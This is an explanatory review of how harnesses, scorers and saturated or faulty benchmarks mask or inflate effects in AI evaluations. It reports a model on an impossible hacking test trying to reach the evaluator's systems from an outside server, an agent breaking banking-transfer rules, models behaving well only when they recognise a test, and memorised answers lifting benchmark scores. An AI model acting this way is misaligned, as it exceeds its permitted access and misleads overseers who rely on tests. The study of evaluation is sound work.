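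The opposing reading is that only completing the whole sequence matters, because someone who fails at any core task can't produce a virus. Active Site made it the main outcome for that reason. The pooled model was a post hoc analysis, and the researchers describe the step-level results as exploratory. Progress on early steps also doesn't necessarily lead to success. In molecular cloning, the AI arm led at every step except the final one.

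Both readings can be right because they concern different claims. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a large advantage at the whole sequence under these conditions, but weak evidence that they gave none. Hong and colleagues conclude that step-by-step measures "reveal" effects that pass/fail scores miss, a stronger claim than their intervals support for most tasks.

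Cell culture is the task where a real benefit is most plausible. The AI arm finished it about six days sooner on average, an exploratory measure that the researchers had specified before unblinding. Among people who attended nearly all sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (one-sided p = 0.025). But these measures overlap heavily, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks.

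In safety decisions, the harm from a false null depends on what people conclude from the trial. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small reduction seems reasonable because most had expected a much larger effect, but it would be unreasonable to treat the result as proof that AI gave no help.

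Measuring a different kind of outcome can give a very different answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, from multiple-choice questions to coding work. Those with AI access were about four times as accurate as those without it. The contrast with the laboratory trial may reflect a real difference between knowing what to do and being able to do it, as well as the low statistical power of the laboratory endpoint.

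### Other problems in studies of human uplift

Hong and colleagues list several reasons the trial might not match real conditions. They supplied the laboratory and equipment, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. Participants could also choose which tasks to work on, and some tasks opened late or required success on an earlier one. Comparisons on a single task therefore mix the effect of AI with differences in who attempted the task and when.

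Many participants may also have used the models poorly. All participants had four hours of general training, but 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, even though doing so might have helped with practical problems. Both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource. People who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit. In an essay published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's authors warns that such trials measure a model's ability together with people's skill in using it, and might underestimate what a model could contribute in the real world. The author also notes that the trial directly tested only one threat, a novice doing practical work. Studies of whether AI helps teams of experts would be much harder to run.

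The researchers also had to adjust their scoring. On the second day, they added an easier standard for moving on from the warm-up task because so few people were passing it. After the trial, they cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level because the materials they had supplied made the original unrealistic. Keeping the old mark could only have made the main outcome rarer. They made this change before they knew which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen the new mark to favour either arm.

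Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. Their paper, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), describes similar problems across the field. An AI system may change during a study, so participants don't all receive the same intervention. In the laboratory trial, the AI arm gained access to two new models in August. People in a control group may use AI anyway, and four of the 76 in the internet arm said they occasionally had. Participants also know whether they have AI, so their expectations can affect how hard they try.

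Paskov and colleagues sort these problems by whether they threaten the meaning of the measure, the causal comparison or the application of the result elsewhere. They leave out a fourth traditional category, statistical problems such as low power, because their interviewees did not describe difficulties with statistical estimation. That omission is striking, since the studies they discussed had a median of only 110 participants. With 55 people in each of two arms, a pass/fail outcome and a 50% success rate in the control arm, a study can reliably detect only a rise to about 75% or more.

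Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial, which would be worthwhile because the models it tested are now well over a year old. After the results came out, the median forecast was that 7% of an AI arm would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. If the internet arm stayed at 6.6%, a trial of the same size would have about a one-in-four chance of detecting an 11% completion rate in the AI arm, and detecting it reliably would take about 500 people per arm. A graded main outcome, registered in advance, could reduce that number, but the researchers would still need to show that people who get further are more likely to finish.

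## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model fixed

Researchers can run the same language model again with a different scaffold, question format or scorer, rather than only rescoring old results. Any change in the score beyond ordinary run-to-run variation must then come from the harness.

### Seven models, one set of records

Zhang and colleagues built and later audited ComtradeBench, a benchmark of data-gathering tasks. An agent gets a query about trade statistics and access to a deliberately unreliable mock data service. The agent has to fetch every page of results, retry failed requests, remove duplicate records, drop rows that contain only totals, and submit the cleaned records with a summary and a log of the run. A random seed determines the data and the faults, so a scorer can regenerate the correct records for any run.

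On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model averaged 96.8. The script scored almost as high because the scaffold handled the difficult parts of the task, leaving the model little to do but fill in a template.

Separately, the original scorer's largest component gave up to 30 points for "correctness" but only compared the number of submitted rows with the number the agent reported. Another component gave points for logging a retry. Invented records could therefore score as well as correct ones, and even an empty submission with a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1. Correct records with a contradictory summary lost about 0.4.

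Zhang and colleagues then changed the scaffold and the scorer separately. Each of seven models attempted a task with duplicate records five times with the original scaffold and five times without it. Without the scaffold, the model had to make every decision itself. Both the original scorer and a new one graded every run. The new scorer compared the submission with the true records and reported an F1 score. This score is 1 if the submission contains all the correct records and nothing else, and 0 if it contains none of them.

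With the original scaffold, the models' identical data earned 0.987 from the original scorer and 1.000 from the new one, so replacing only the scorer left all seven tied. Without the scaffold, their average scores were:

| Model | Original scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.781 | 1.000 |
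| GPT-4o | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.000 |

Replacing only the scaffold spread the scores out, but the differences were misleading. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18 points apart even though both submitted perfect data in every run. Llama 3.3 scored 0.523 without submitting any correct records.

Only the last column reflects the quality of the models' work. Four models tie at the top and two at the bottom, and each figure comes from just five runs. In a larger experiment with five tasks and ten runs of each, the averages of eight models ranged from 0.974 to zero.

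Removing the scaffold also meant that the models had to write out every record themselves, and the weakest failed at this rather than at handling faults. Llama 3.3 covered about 83% of the records when the scaffold wrote the file, but scored zero on every task without it. One task, with 750 records, was meant to test whether agents drop rows of totals, but the limit on output length capped the F1 score at 0.26 for some models and 0.46 for others, and no model averaged above 0.127. Training a model to drop these rows more reliably would have had no effect on its score with the original scaffold, which dropped the rows itself, and hardly any without it. Zhang and colleagues left the task out of their averages.

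In a repeat of the duplicates task without the original scaffold, GPT-4o succeeded in 14 of 30 runs. It began every run by requesting page 0 from a service that numbers its pages from 1. In the successful runs it then tried another page. In the other 16 it repeated the same request until it gave up, partly because the error message carried the same "retry" flag as a temporary fault. Training the model to try something different after a rejection could have roughly doubled its score on this task without the scaffold, but the score would not have changed with the original scaffold in place.

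### Decisions that belong to the model

Zhang and colleagues generalise from this case in two propositions about S(m, c, j), the score of model m with scaffold c and scorer j. They first state that if the scaffold makes every important decision, and the score depends only on form and on what the agent reports about itself, then S is the same for any two models that fill in the template alike. Nothing calculated from the leaderboard can then reveal a property of the models. They also state that if the model makes every important decision, and the score always rises with the true quality of the work, then a difference in S between two models facing the same faults reflects a difference in their behaviour.

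The first proposition includes an unnecessary assumption. In the experiment above, the scaffold was enough to produce the tie, even with a scorer that checked the records. The fault in the scorer still matters because it gives good and bad work the same score when the models' work does differ.

The decisions a benchmark claims to measure must therefore be among those the harness leaves to the model (D_claimed ⊆ D_model). If a benchmark fails this condition, its developers can either return the decisions to the model or relabel the score as the performance of the model and scaffold together. Relabelling is reasonable for a customer who will use the whole system, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether a training method worked, because the training still can't change the score.

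### A stress test with 99.8% power

In June 2026, before this audit, Zhang and colleagues registered a prediction that agents would do worse if faults intensified as the agent made progress than if they stayed constant at the same average intensity. Three models each attempted a 75-record task 20 times under each condition, for a total of 120 episodes. Fault intensity rose from 0 to 1 in the escalating condition and stayed at 0.6 in the constant one. Rows of totals appeared only above 0.7, so only the escalating condition had them, and the researchers expected these rows to cause much of the difference.

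The plan was to remove the scaffold and use the original scorer. The actual experiment used a partial scaffold that left the model to decide only whether to retry or skip a failed request, and it scored the agent on the share of the true records it had fetched. The scorer removed duplicates and totals before counting, so neither could lower the score. Retries carried no penalty, so failed requests couldn't lower it either. A model could change its score only by skipping a page, and no model ever did.

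The estimated effect was 0.000 for every model, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.007. That narrow interval looks like good evidence that escalation doesn't matter only if the reader doesn't know how the harness worked. The calculated power of 0.998 was no more informative, because it was for an effect of 0.209 that the simulation applied directly to the scores and not to the models' behaviour. The 0.209 came from an earlier result that the researchers now attribute to the scaffold, a single seed, and a slow model running into a step limit.

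The same harness would have detected an intervention that trained the models to skip failed pages, because their scores would have changed. Whether a harness detects an intervention therefore depends on the intervention's effect as well as on the harness, and a harness that detected one intervention can still miss the next.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the test as registered. GPT-5 scored 0.011 lower under escalating faults (p = 0.034). Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.005 and 0.016 lower, but neither difference was significant. The registered rule required an effect in at least one leading reasoning model, so GPT-5's result counted as a confirmation. But when the researchers graded the same runs against the true records, GPT-5's difference was practically zero. The effect came only from parts of the original score unrelated to the records' accuracy. The researchers attribute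 the effect to the scorer and don't dismiss it as noise, though chance remains a plausible explanation for such a small effect in one model.

They also tried a version, not registered in advance, in which skipping had consequences. The agent could make eight requests to fetch five pages, and in the escalating condition it lost three requests partway through. The models now skipped 38 times in 120 episodes, and all three scored lower under escalation, by 0.046 to 0.087. But a fixed rule that always retried, without a language model, scored 0.096 lower. Once no requests were spare, retrying one page meant losing another, so retrying and skipping led to the same result. When the agent still had four spare requests after the cut, it could retry without losing another page, and the drop in score almost disappeared. The models' decisions could affect the score only between these extremes, so differences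 can go undetected when the request budget is too tight as well as when it is too generous.

### Four scaffolds on τ-bench

Zhang and colleagues also examined τ-bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated user. Its scorer checks the final state of a database. When they corrupted one database entry in a successful run, the score fell from 1 to 0, so this scorer doesn't have ComtradeBench's fault. But the software comes with four scaffolds, and the researchers ran three models with each of them on the same 15 retail tasks.

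| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one scaffold and came last under another. Its score varied by 0.267, which is only four tasks out of 15. This was the largest of the 18 differences between two scaffolds for the same model, so it probably overstates the typical effect. Each model attempted each task once per scaffold, and no model's best and worst scaffolds differed significantly. When the researchers repeated one of the twelve model-scaffold combinations with nothing changed, the score rose by 0.133.

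ReAct came last for all three models, which is better evidence of a scaffold effect. If the scaffolds were equally good, the same scaffold would come last all three times in about one case in 16. A real effect is therefore likely but not certain, and its size is unclear.

Chen corrected only the scoring and left the agents' τ-bench runs unchanged, which avoided run-to-run variation. When Chen replayed the recorded actions on a clean database, the number of episodes that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883.

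In another experiment, Chen changed the language of the simulated user. With the corrected scoring, this made no clear difference to the overall success rate, but it changed one agent's rate of degenerate runs by a factor of two to ten. Reporting only the success rate would have missed this effect. The effect reversed in a second set of tasks, so it does not hold for the agent in general.

### The same questions with and without answer options

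The format of a question can matter as much as the scaffold. For *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras put 220 questions to five models in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. This experiment collected 4,400 answers and was separate from the 60,112 evaluations in the main study.

| Benchmark | What a good score means | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
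| Sycophancy | The model doesn't just agree with the user's opinion | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | It avoids social stereotypes | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| AI factual recall | It knows facts about AI systems | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | It answers exam questions correctly | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The differences don't show that models behave more safely when they answer freely. A program read the multiple-choice answers and a judge model graded the open-ended ones, so each difference combines a change in behaviour with a change in scoring. A language model separately checked 30 open-ended BBQ answers and found no sign that the judge was too lenient, but the sample was small.

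The question format affects what an experiment can detect. Only five of the 600 open-ended BBQ answers were unsafe, compared with 34 of the multiple-choice answers. If a method halved the number of biased answers, its effect would be very hard to detect in the open-ended version. The format also changed which model scored best on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 led on multiple choice with 57.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 led on open-ended questions with 75.0%.

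Format may also explain much of the largest scaffold effect in the main study. The map-reduce scaffold lowered the average safety score from 75.9% to 68.6%. Since its worker models usually didn't receive the answer options, Gringras tested a version that added the options to every worker's prompt. Five models answered the same 200 questions in each condition, giving 854 safe answers out of 1,000 without a scaffold, 681 with map-reduce, and 784 with map-reduce and the options restored.

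Restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss overall, ranging from 91% for Claude Opus 4.6 to none for Llama 4. The new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, and that instruction alone may have helped. Gringras concludes that anyone who evaluates these models with this scaffold will see the drop, but that the drop isn't a straightforward sign of worse alignment.

The wording of a scaffold's internal prompts also affects scores. In another experiment, Gringras kept the number of model calls fixed and varied how strongly the prompts told the model to check its answer. The strongest instruction to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy for all six models, by 2.3 to 22 points compared with answering directly. Much of the loss came from questions where the passage gave a clear answer but the model now said it couldn't tell. The strongest instruction to look for misconceptions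 raised TruthfulQA accuracy by 18.7 points for Llama 4, which started at 69.0%, but by only 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6, which started at 98.3% and had almost no room to improve.

### Opposite changes in a pooled average

In the main study of *Safety Under Scaffolding*, map-reduce raised the pooled score on the sycophancy benchmark by a non-significant 0.4 points, but pooling concealed two large effects. The figures below are the percentages of answers in which the model did not simply agree with the user.

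| Model | No scaffold | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| Pooled | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 |

With about 500 questions per model, the changes for Llama 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are far too large to be chance. The null result holds for the average of the five models but not for either of those two. More questions would only make the estimate of that near-zero average more precise. A safety method tested on several models could produce the same pattern, and reporting only the pooled effect would hide it.

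Gringras suggests that the models differed partly in how often they repeated the user's political leaning, values or stated opinions in the sub-questions that map-reduce has them write first. When the sub-questions repeated these details, 74.6% of the final answers were sycophantic, compared with 60.3% when they didn't. Claude Opus 4.6 repeated them on half of the questions and Llama 4 on a quarter. The analysis was exploratory, and questions that invite the repetition may also be harder to answer independently, so the result doesn't establish that the repetition caused the sycophancy.

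An equivalence test on a pooled average has the same limitation. The multi-agent scaffold, in which a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, met the two-point margin on the pooled safety score but on only one of the four benchmarks individually. On BBQ, it raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions with no clear answer and lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions with a clear answer. The critic seems to have made the models less likely to give a definite answer, and gains on other benchmarks offset most of the loss.

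Changes on individual questions can also cancel out in the overall score. Under map-reduce, 30.9% of the answers on the AI factual recall test switched between right and wrong, but the overall score fell by only 0.8 points. Some of those switches are probably ordinary variation between runs.

The keyword rule that Gringras used to detect refusals in an earlier version of the study mostly created or exaggerated effects rather than hiding them. Its labels agreed poorly with those of the judge model that replaced it (a kappa of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and it tended to mislabel wordy reasoning as partial compliance. Measured with the keyword rule, DeepSeek V3.2's handling of borderline requests softened by 14.2 points, but measured with the judge, it shifted 3.6 points in the opposite direction. Switching to the judge also lowered the apparent rate at which the scaffold's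 internal calls leaked information from 39.3% to 4.4%.

Gringras built the software for the study mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Leaving that model out reduced the pooled map-reduce effect from 7.3 points to 5.6, but didn't change the conclusion that this scaffold lowers measured safety.

### No credit for "I don't know"

Some harnesses let the model behave differently but have no scoring category for the new behaviour. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that the usual way of grading factual questions has this fault and encourages models to make things up. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. A model therefore gets the highest average score by always guessing, however unsure it is.

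A review of ten popular benchmarks found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale that could give partial credit, but its rubric may still rate "I don't know" below a reasonable answer containing errors. The argument later appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). A companion article, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that no model can reach 100% accuracy because some questions have no available answer. Saying "I don't know" is the best possible response to those questions, but accuracy scoring gives it no credit.

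Suppose a model answers 100 questions, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. After training to admit uncertainty, it gets 58 right and 12 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 30. It makes 28 fewer errors and gives two fewer correct answers, so the share of its answers that are right rises from 60% to 83%. But its accuracy over all 100 questions falls from 60% to 58%. If the two versions of the model answered separate random samples of questions, a study would need about 9,500 questions per arm to detect that difference, so most studies would report no effect. In a study large enough to detect it, the training would appear to have made the model slightly worse.

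Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. The average value of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the target. The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% target as two points, but its own formula gives three.

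| Scoring rule | Total before training | Total after training |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty for a wrong answer | 60 | 58 |
| One point off (50% target) | 20 | 46 |
| Three points off (75% target) | −60 | 22 |
| Nine points off (90% target) | −300 | −50 |

The trained model does better at any target above about 7%. If a wrong answer loses one point, a study would need only about 170 questions per arm to detect the improvement. These totals come from rescoring the same answers under the new rules, which is enough to show that the original scorer missed the improvement. In a real evaluation, the model should know the rule beforehand, because when it should stop guessing depends on the penalty.

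The penalty also avoids rewarding a model that always says "I don't know". Counting only wrong answers would give that model a perfect score, but this rule gives it zero. Accuracy alone is still a sensible score when wrong answers do no harm, for instance when the user can check each suggestion immediately.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar training, which rewarded models for abstaining. It found that moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. Right/wrong grading would record only the harm from such training, not the benefit.

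Adding a third category requires a rule for what belongs in it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of how open models respond to stated scoring rules, counts an answer as an abstention if a reasoning model runs out of tokens before finishing its reasoning. Under that rule, training that only made a model think for longer could appear to make it more humble. The study's main grader is a language model, but it also uses a fixed list of phrases as an alternative. This method checks only the first sentence of a reply for phrases such as "unknown" or "not sure", so it misses doubt that is first expressed later.

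### Violations that a safeguard blocks

A safety test can also miss a change in behaviour because the harness prevents the behaviour from having any effect. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave two open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, control of a simulated bank account. The rules forbade transfers of more than $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. They ran the same requests in three conditions. In the first, the model could only answer in writing. In the second, it could make transfers and the software let violations go through. In the third, the software blocked violations.

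In its written answers, Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rules, but when it could make transfers, it broke them in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on the kind of request. A written test would therefore have given it a perfect score before any safety training, and could not have shown whether training reduced these violations.

For requests involving arithmetic, Yu and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 attempted violations in 82% of cases but that violations took effect in only 41%. They conclude that the safeguard prevented about half of the unsafe actions and that counting outcomes underestimates the risk. The comparison doesn't quite support these conclusions, because the 82% comes from the condition with blocking and the 41% from the condition without it, so blocking can't explain the lower figure.

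The gap may come partly from how the researchers counted. The paper describes 50 cases for each kind of request in each condition, but reports a sample of 100 for this comparison. Combining the two conditions in which the model could make transfers would give that number. If the model attempted a violation in 41 of the 50 cases in each condition, there would be 82 attempts in 100 cases and 41 completed violations, simply because half of the cases were subject to blocking. The published figures don't show whether this happened.

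The distinction between attempts and effects matters even if this estimate of the gap is unreliable. Suppose training cuts the rate of attempted violations from 80% to 20%, and the software blocks every attempt. A harness that counts completed transfers will record no violations with or without the training. But the training would matter a great deal if someone later used the model without the safeguard, or with one that misses some violations. A researcher can still measure the training's effect by counting blocked attempts, if the harness logged them.

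### From a changed score to a missed effect

All of these experiments show that scores depend on the harness, but a harness can change every score without hiding the effect of an intervention. For example, a new question format might raise an untrained model's score from 40% to 60% and a trained model's score from 50% to 70%. Training adds ten points under either format.

To show that a harness hides an effect, researchers have to test the model with and without the intervention in two harnesses and compare the two differences. If the effect is present in one harness and absent in the other, confirming that the harnesses differ takes about four times as many runs in total as detecting the effect in the first harness alone. Researchers need fewer runs if only the scorer changes, because both scorers can grade the same runs.

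The registered repeat of the ComtradeBench stress test comes closest to this design, since the researchers compared the same two conditions under two scorers. But they varied the faults rather than the model, and the effect appeared only under the scorer they had already found to be defective, so the repeat is a better example of a possible false effect than of a false null. The experiments on scaffolds and formats mostly compare different models or harnesses, and don't include an intervention known to have worked.

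They also can't show how many published null results are false. Researchers tend to examine a harness closely after something looks wrong, as with ComtradeBench's tied leaderboard or the drop in safety scores under map-reduce, so these cases aren't a representative sample. When Zhang and colleagues classified the scorers of nine agent benchmarks, mostly by reading their code, ComtradeBench's was the only one that graded form and self-reports alone. Six mainly checked outcomes, one checked whether the agent's calls matched a specification, and one relied on a judge model. Scorers that grade only form and self-reports may therefore be uncommon. The classification didn't cover how many decisions each benchmark's scaffold takes away from the model, so it can't show how common that second fault is.

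## Surveys of benchmarks at their ceiling or floor

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-only benchmarks and classed 29 as saturated. Because the survey didn't start from a suspicious result, it gives a better idea of how often benchmarks stop distinguishing between models than studies that did.

Akhtar and colleagues took most of the 60 benchmarks from 61 model cards and technical reports by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They kept benchmarks that appeared in at least five of these documents and had a usable leaderboard, then added others to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. The survey therefore describes prominent benchmarks, which developers have had the most reason to optimise for.

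### Saturation, stagnation and the index

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest the benchmark allows. If the leading models are tied well below that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. A stagnated benchmark may distinguish between models again, because the tie may come from noise, faulty questions or a weakness that current models share, and a new kind of model could break it. A saturated benchmark leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

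To put a number on this, they compare the best score on the leaderboard, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. With n questions in the benchmark and scores written as fractions, the index is

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n)

index = e^(−R²)

R is the gap between the two models divided by an estimate of the gap's standard error. The index is 1 if the models tie and approaches 0 as the gap grows. A benchmark counts as saturated if its index is 0.7 or above.

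On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, OpenAI's o3 led with 99.2% and Claude Opus 4 was fifth with 98.2%. The square root of 500 is 22.4, so the standard error is √((0.0079 + 0.0177) ÷ 22.4), or 0.034. Dividing the 0.010 gap between the two scores by this error gives an R of 0.30 and an index of 0.92. Thirteen other benchmarks had an index of 0.9 or more.

### What went with saturation

Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend was weak and not statistically significant on its own, but age was still one of the two strongest predictors in a regression that included the benchmarks' other properties.

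Several features meant to protect benchmarks from saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were saturated about as often as multiple-choice ones, and benchmarks with questions built from templates were saturated about as often as those without. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Keeping the test questions private showed no clear benefit either, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a sizeable one. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, but Akhtar and colleagues warn that age may still explain part of the difference.

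The survey finds that larger benchmarks are less saturated partly because the formula for the index includes the number of questions, n. Adding questions lowers the index even if every model's score stays the same. More questions do make small differences easier to detect, but the survey can't show that they also slow the convergence of scores.

### What the index counts as a tie

To calculate a standard error, Akhtar and colleagues divide the variance by the square root of n, rather than by n as usual, and then take the square root of the result. They did this because a few benchmarks have hundreds of thousands of questions, and the usual formula would give those benchmarks very low standard errors. The change also makes the standard error several times larger. The first four columns below come from their worked examples, and the last gives the same gap in ordinary standard errors.

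| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth, in points | Index | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 8.7 |

A gap of about two standard errors is enough for significance at the usual level, so an ordinary test would separate LiveCodeBench's first and fifth models even though the benchmark counts as saturated. The discrepancy grows with the size of the benchmark. With 10,000 questions, scores of 90% and 88% would give an index of about 0.8, although they are 4.5 ordinary standard errors apart.

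The larger error has some justification, because the ordinary formula covers only chance variation in which questions are in the test, while leaderboard scores also vary with prompts, judge models and reruns. But the choice of a square root isn't based on any measurement of that extra noise. When Akhtar and colleagues used n instead of its square root, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same band of the five-band index. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the count of 29.

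The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues treat the best observed score as the ceiling, so the leading model is at the ceiling by definition, and the index doesn't account for how close the scores are to 100%. LiveBench, which they describe as a case of stagnation, has the highest index in the table at a score of only about 79%. Some of the 29 benchmarks may still have plenty of room for a better model.

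### The baseline decides what an experiment can detect

A saturated benchmark can still work well in an experiment, because the saturation index describes the leading models and the experiment may use a weaker one. On MATH-500, a small model that starts at 50% has plenty of room to improve, but for a leading model that starts at 98%, removing a fifth of its errors would raise the score by only 0.4 points.

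A benchmark can also be too hard for the model being tested. Of the five benchmarks in the table, Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, separated the leading models best. A small model that can answer almost none of the questions would be at the floor, and most improvements to it would not show in its score.

The harness can change the baseline score as much as the choice of model does. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, tested four models on nine benchmarks with different harnesses and "skills", which are reusable written instructions added to the prompt. On Amazon SOP, a benchmark that tests whether an agent follows business procedures, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 2.6 out of 100, GPT-5.6-sol 58.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 82.7 in the most basic harness without a skill. In a harness that reports errors and allows retries,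 GPT-5.6-sol scored 100. No skill could have improved on that, so a null result there would give no information about the skill. In the basic harness, the same model could have gained more than 40 points on the same tasks.

Before running a study, an experimenter learns more from a pilot run of the untreated model than from how a survey classifies the benchmark. Experimenters similarly apply the 15% rule for floors and ceilings to the people or tasks in their own study.

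### Correct solutions that fail the test

A benchmark's real ceiling can be well below 100%. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a bug in an open-source program, and each fix must pass hidden tests. By early 2026 the best score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models were to blame for the remaining failures.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

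- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of implementation that the task didn't specify. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct fix that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features the task never mentioned. One task came from a code change that fixed three problems, but its description covered only one of them.
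- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The audit covered tasks that o3 found hard, so its 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks among the 138 audited are 16% of the benchmark's 500. If a model can't legitimately pass those 82, its highest possible score is about 84%.

A null result is weaker evidence that an intervention doesn't work when many of the model's remaining failures are on faulty tasks. A model that scores 80.9% on a 500-task benchmark fails about 95 tasks and appears to have 19 points left to gain. If 82 of those failures are on faulty tasks, it can improve on only 13. An intervention that enabled it to solve five of the 13 would be a considerable success, but the score would rise by only one point. Even if the model lost nothing elsewhere, a test that pairs the results by task would give a p-value of 0.06.

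A model can score above this ceiling if it has seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its reasoning used information recalled from the software's release notes about a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description didn't mention. All the leading models that OpenAI probed could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions. Above a certain point, a training method that exposes a model to more of this material may raise the score more than one that makes it a better programmer. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

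OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro too. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

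Models had already scored above 70%, so this doesn't imply a ceiling there. Some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient, so an incomplete fix can pass. Lenient tests also hide improvements, since a model that learns to complete the fix scores no higher. The human reviewers chose lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all the tasks, more than twice the share in the automated review.

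OpenAI uses evaluations like those examined in both audits to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. A hidden ceiling could make a more capable model look no more dangerous than the previous one.

A fault in a test can also put every model at the floor. The UK's AI Security Institute describes a hacking test that was impossible to solve because staff had misconfigured it. An honest model could only score zero, however skilled. The model being tested instead tried to access the institute's evaluation systems from an outside server, which set off a security alert.

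### Safety tests that models recognise

Many safety tests count bad behaviour, so a well-behaved model scores at the floor. That score may reflect how the model behaves outside tests, but some models can tell that they are being tested. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, an experiment will find little misbehaviour with or without the safety method under study.

Suppose a method halves a model's misbehaviour rate from 20% to 10% when the model doesn't suspect a test. A study would need about 200 runs per arm to detect this. If the model recognises the test in 90% of runs and always behaves well in those, the measured rates fall to 2% and 1%, and the study needs about 2,300 runs per arm. If the model recognises the test in every run, both measured rates are 0%, and no number of runs would detect the method's effect.

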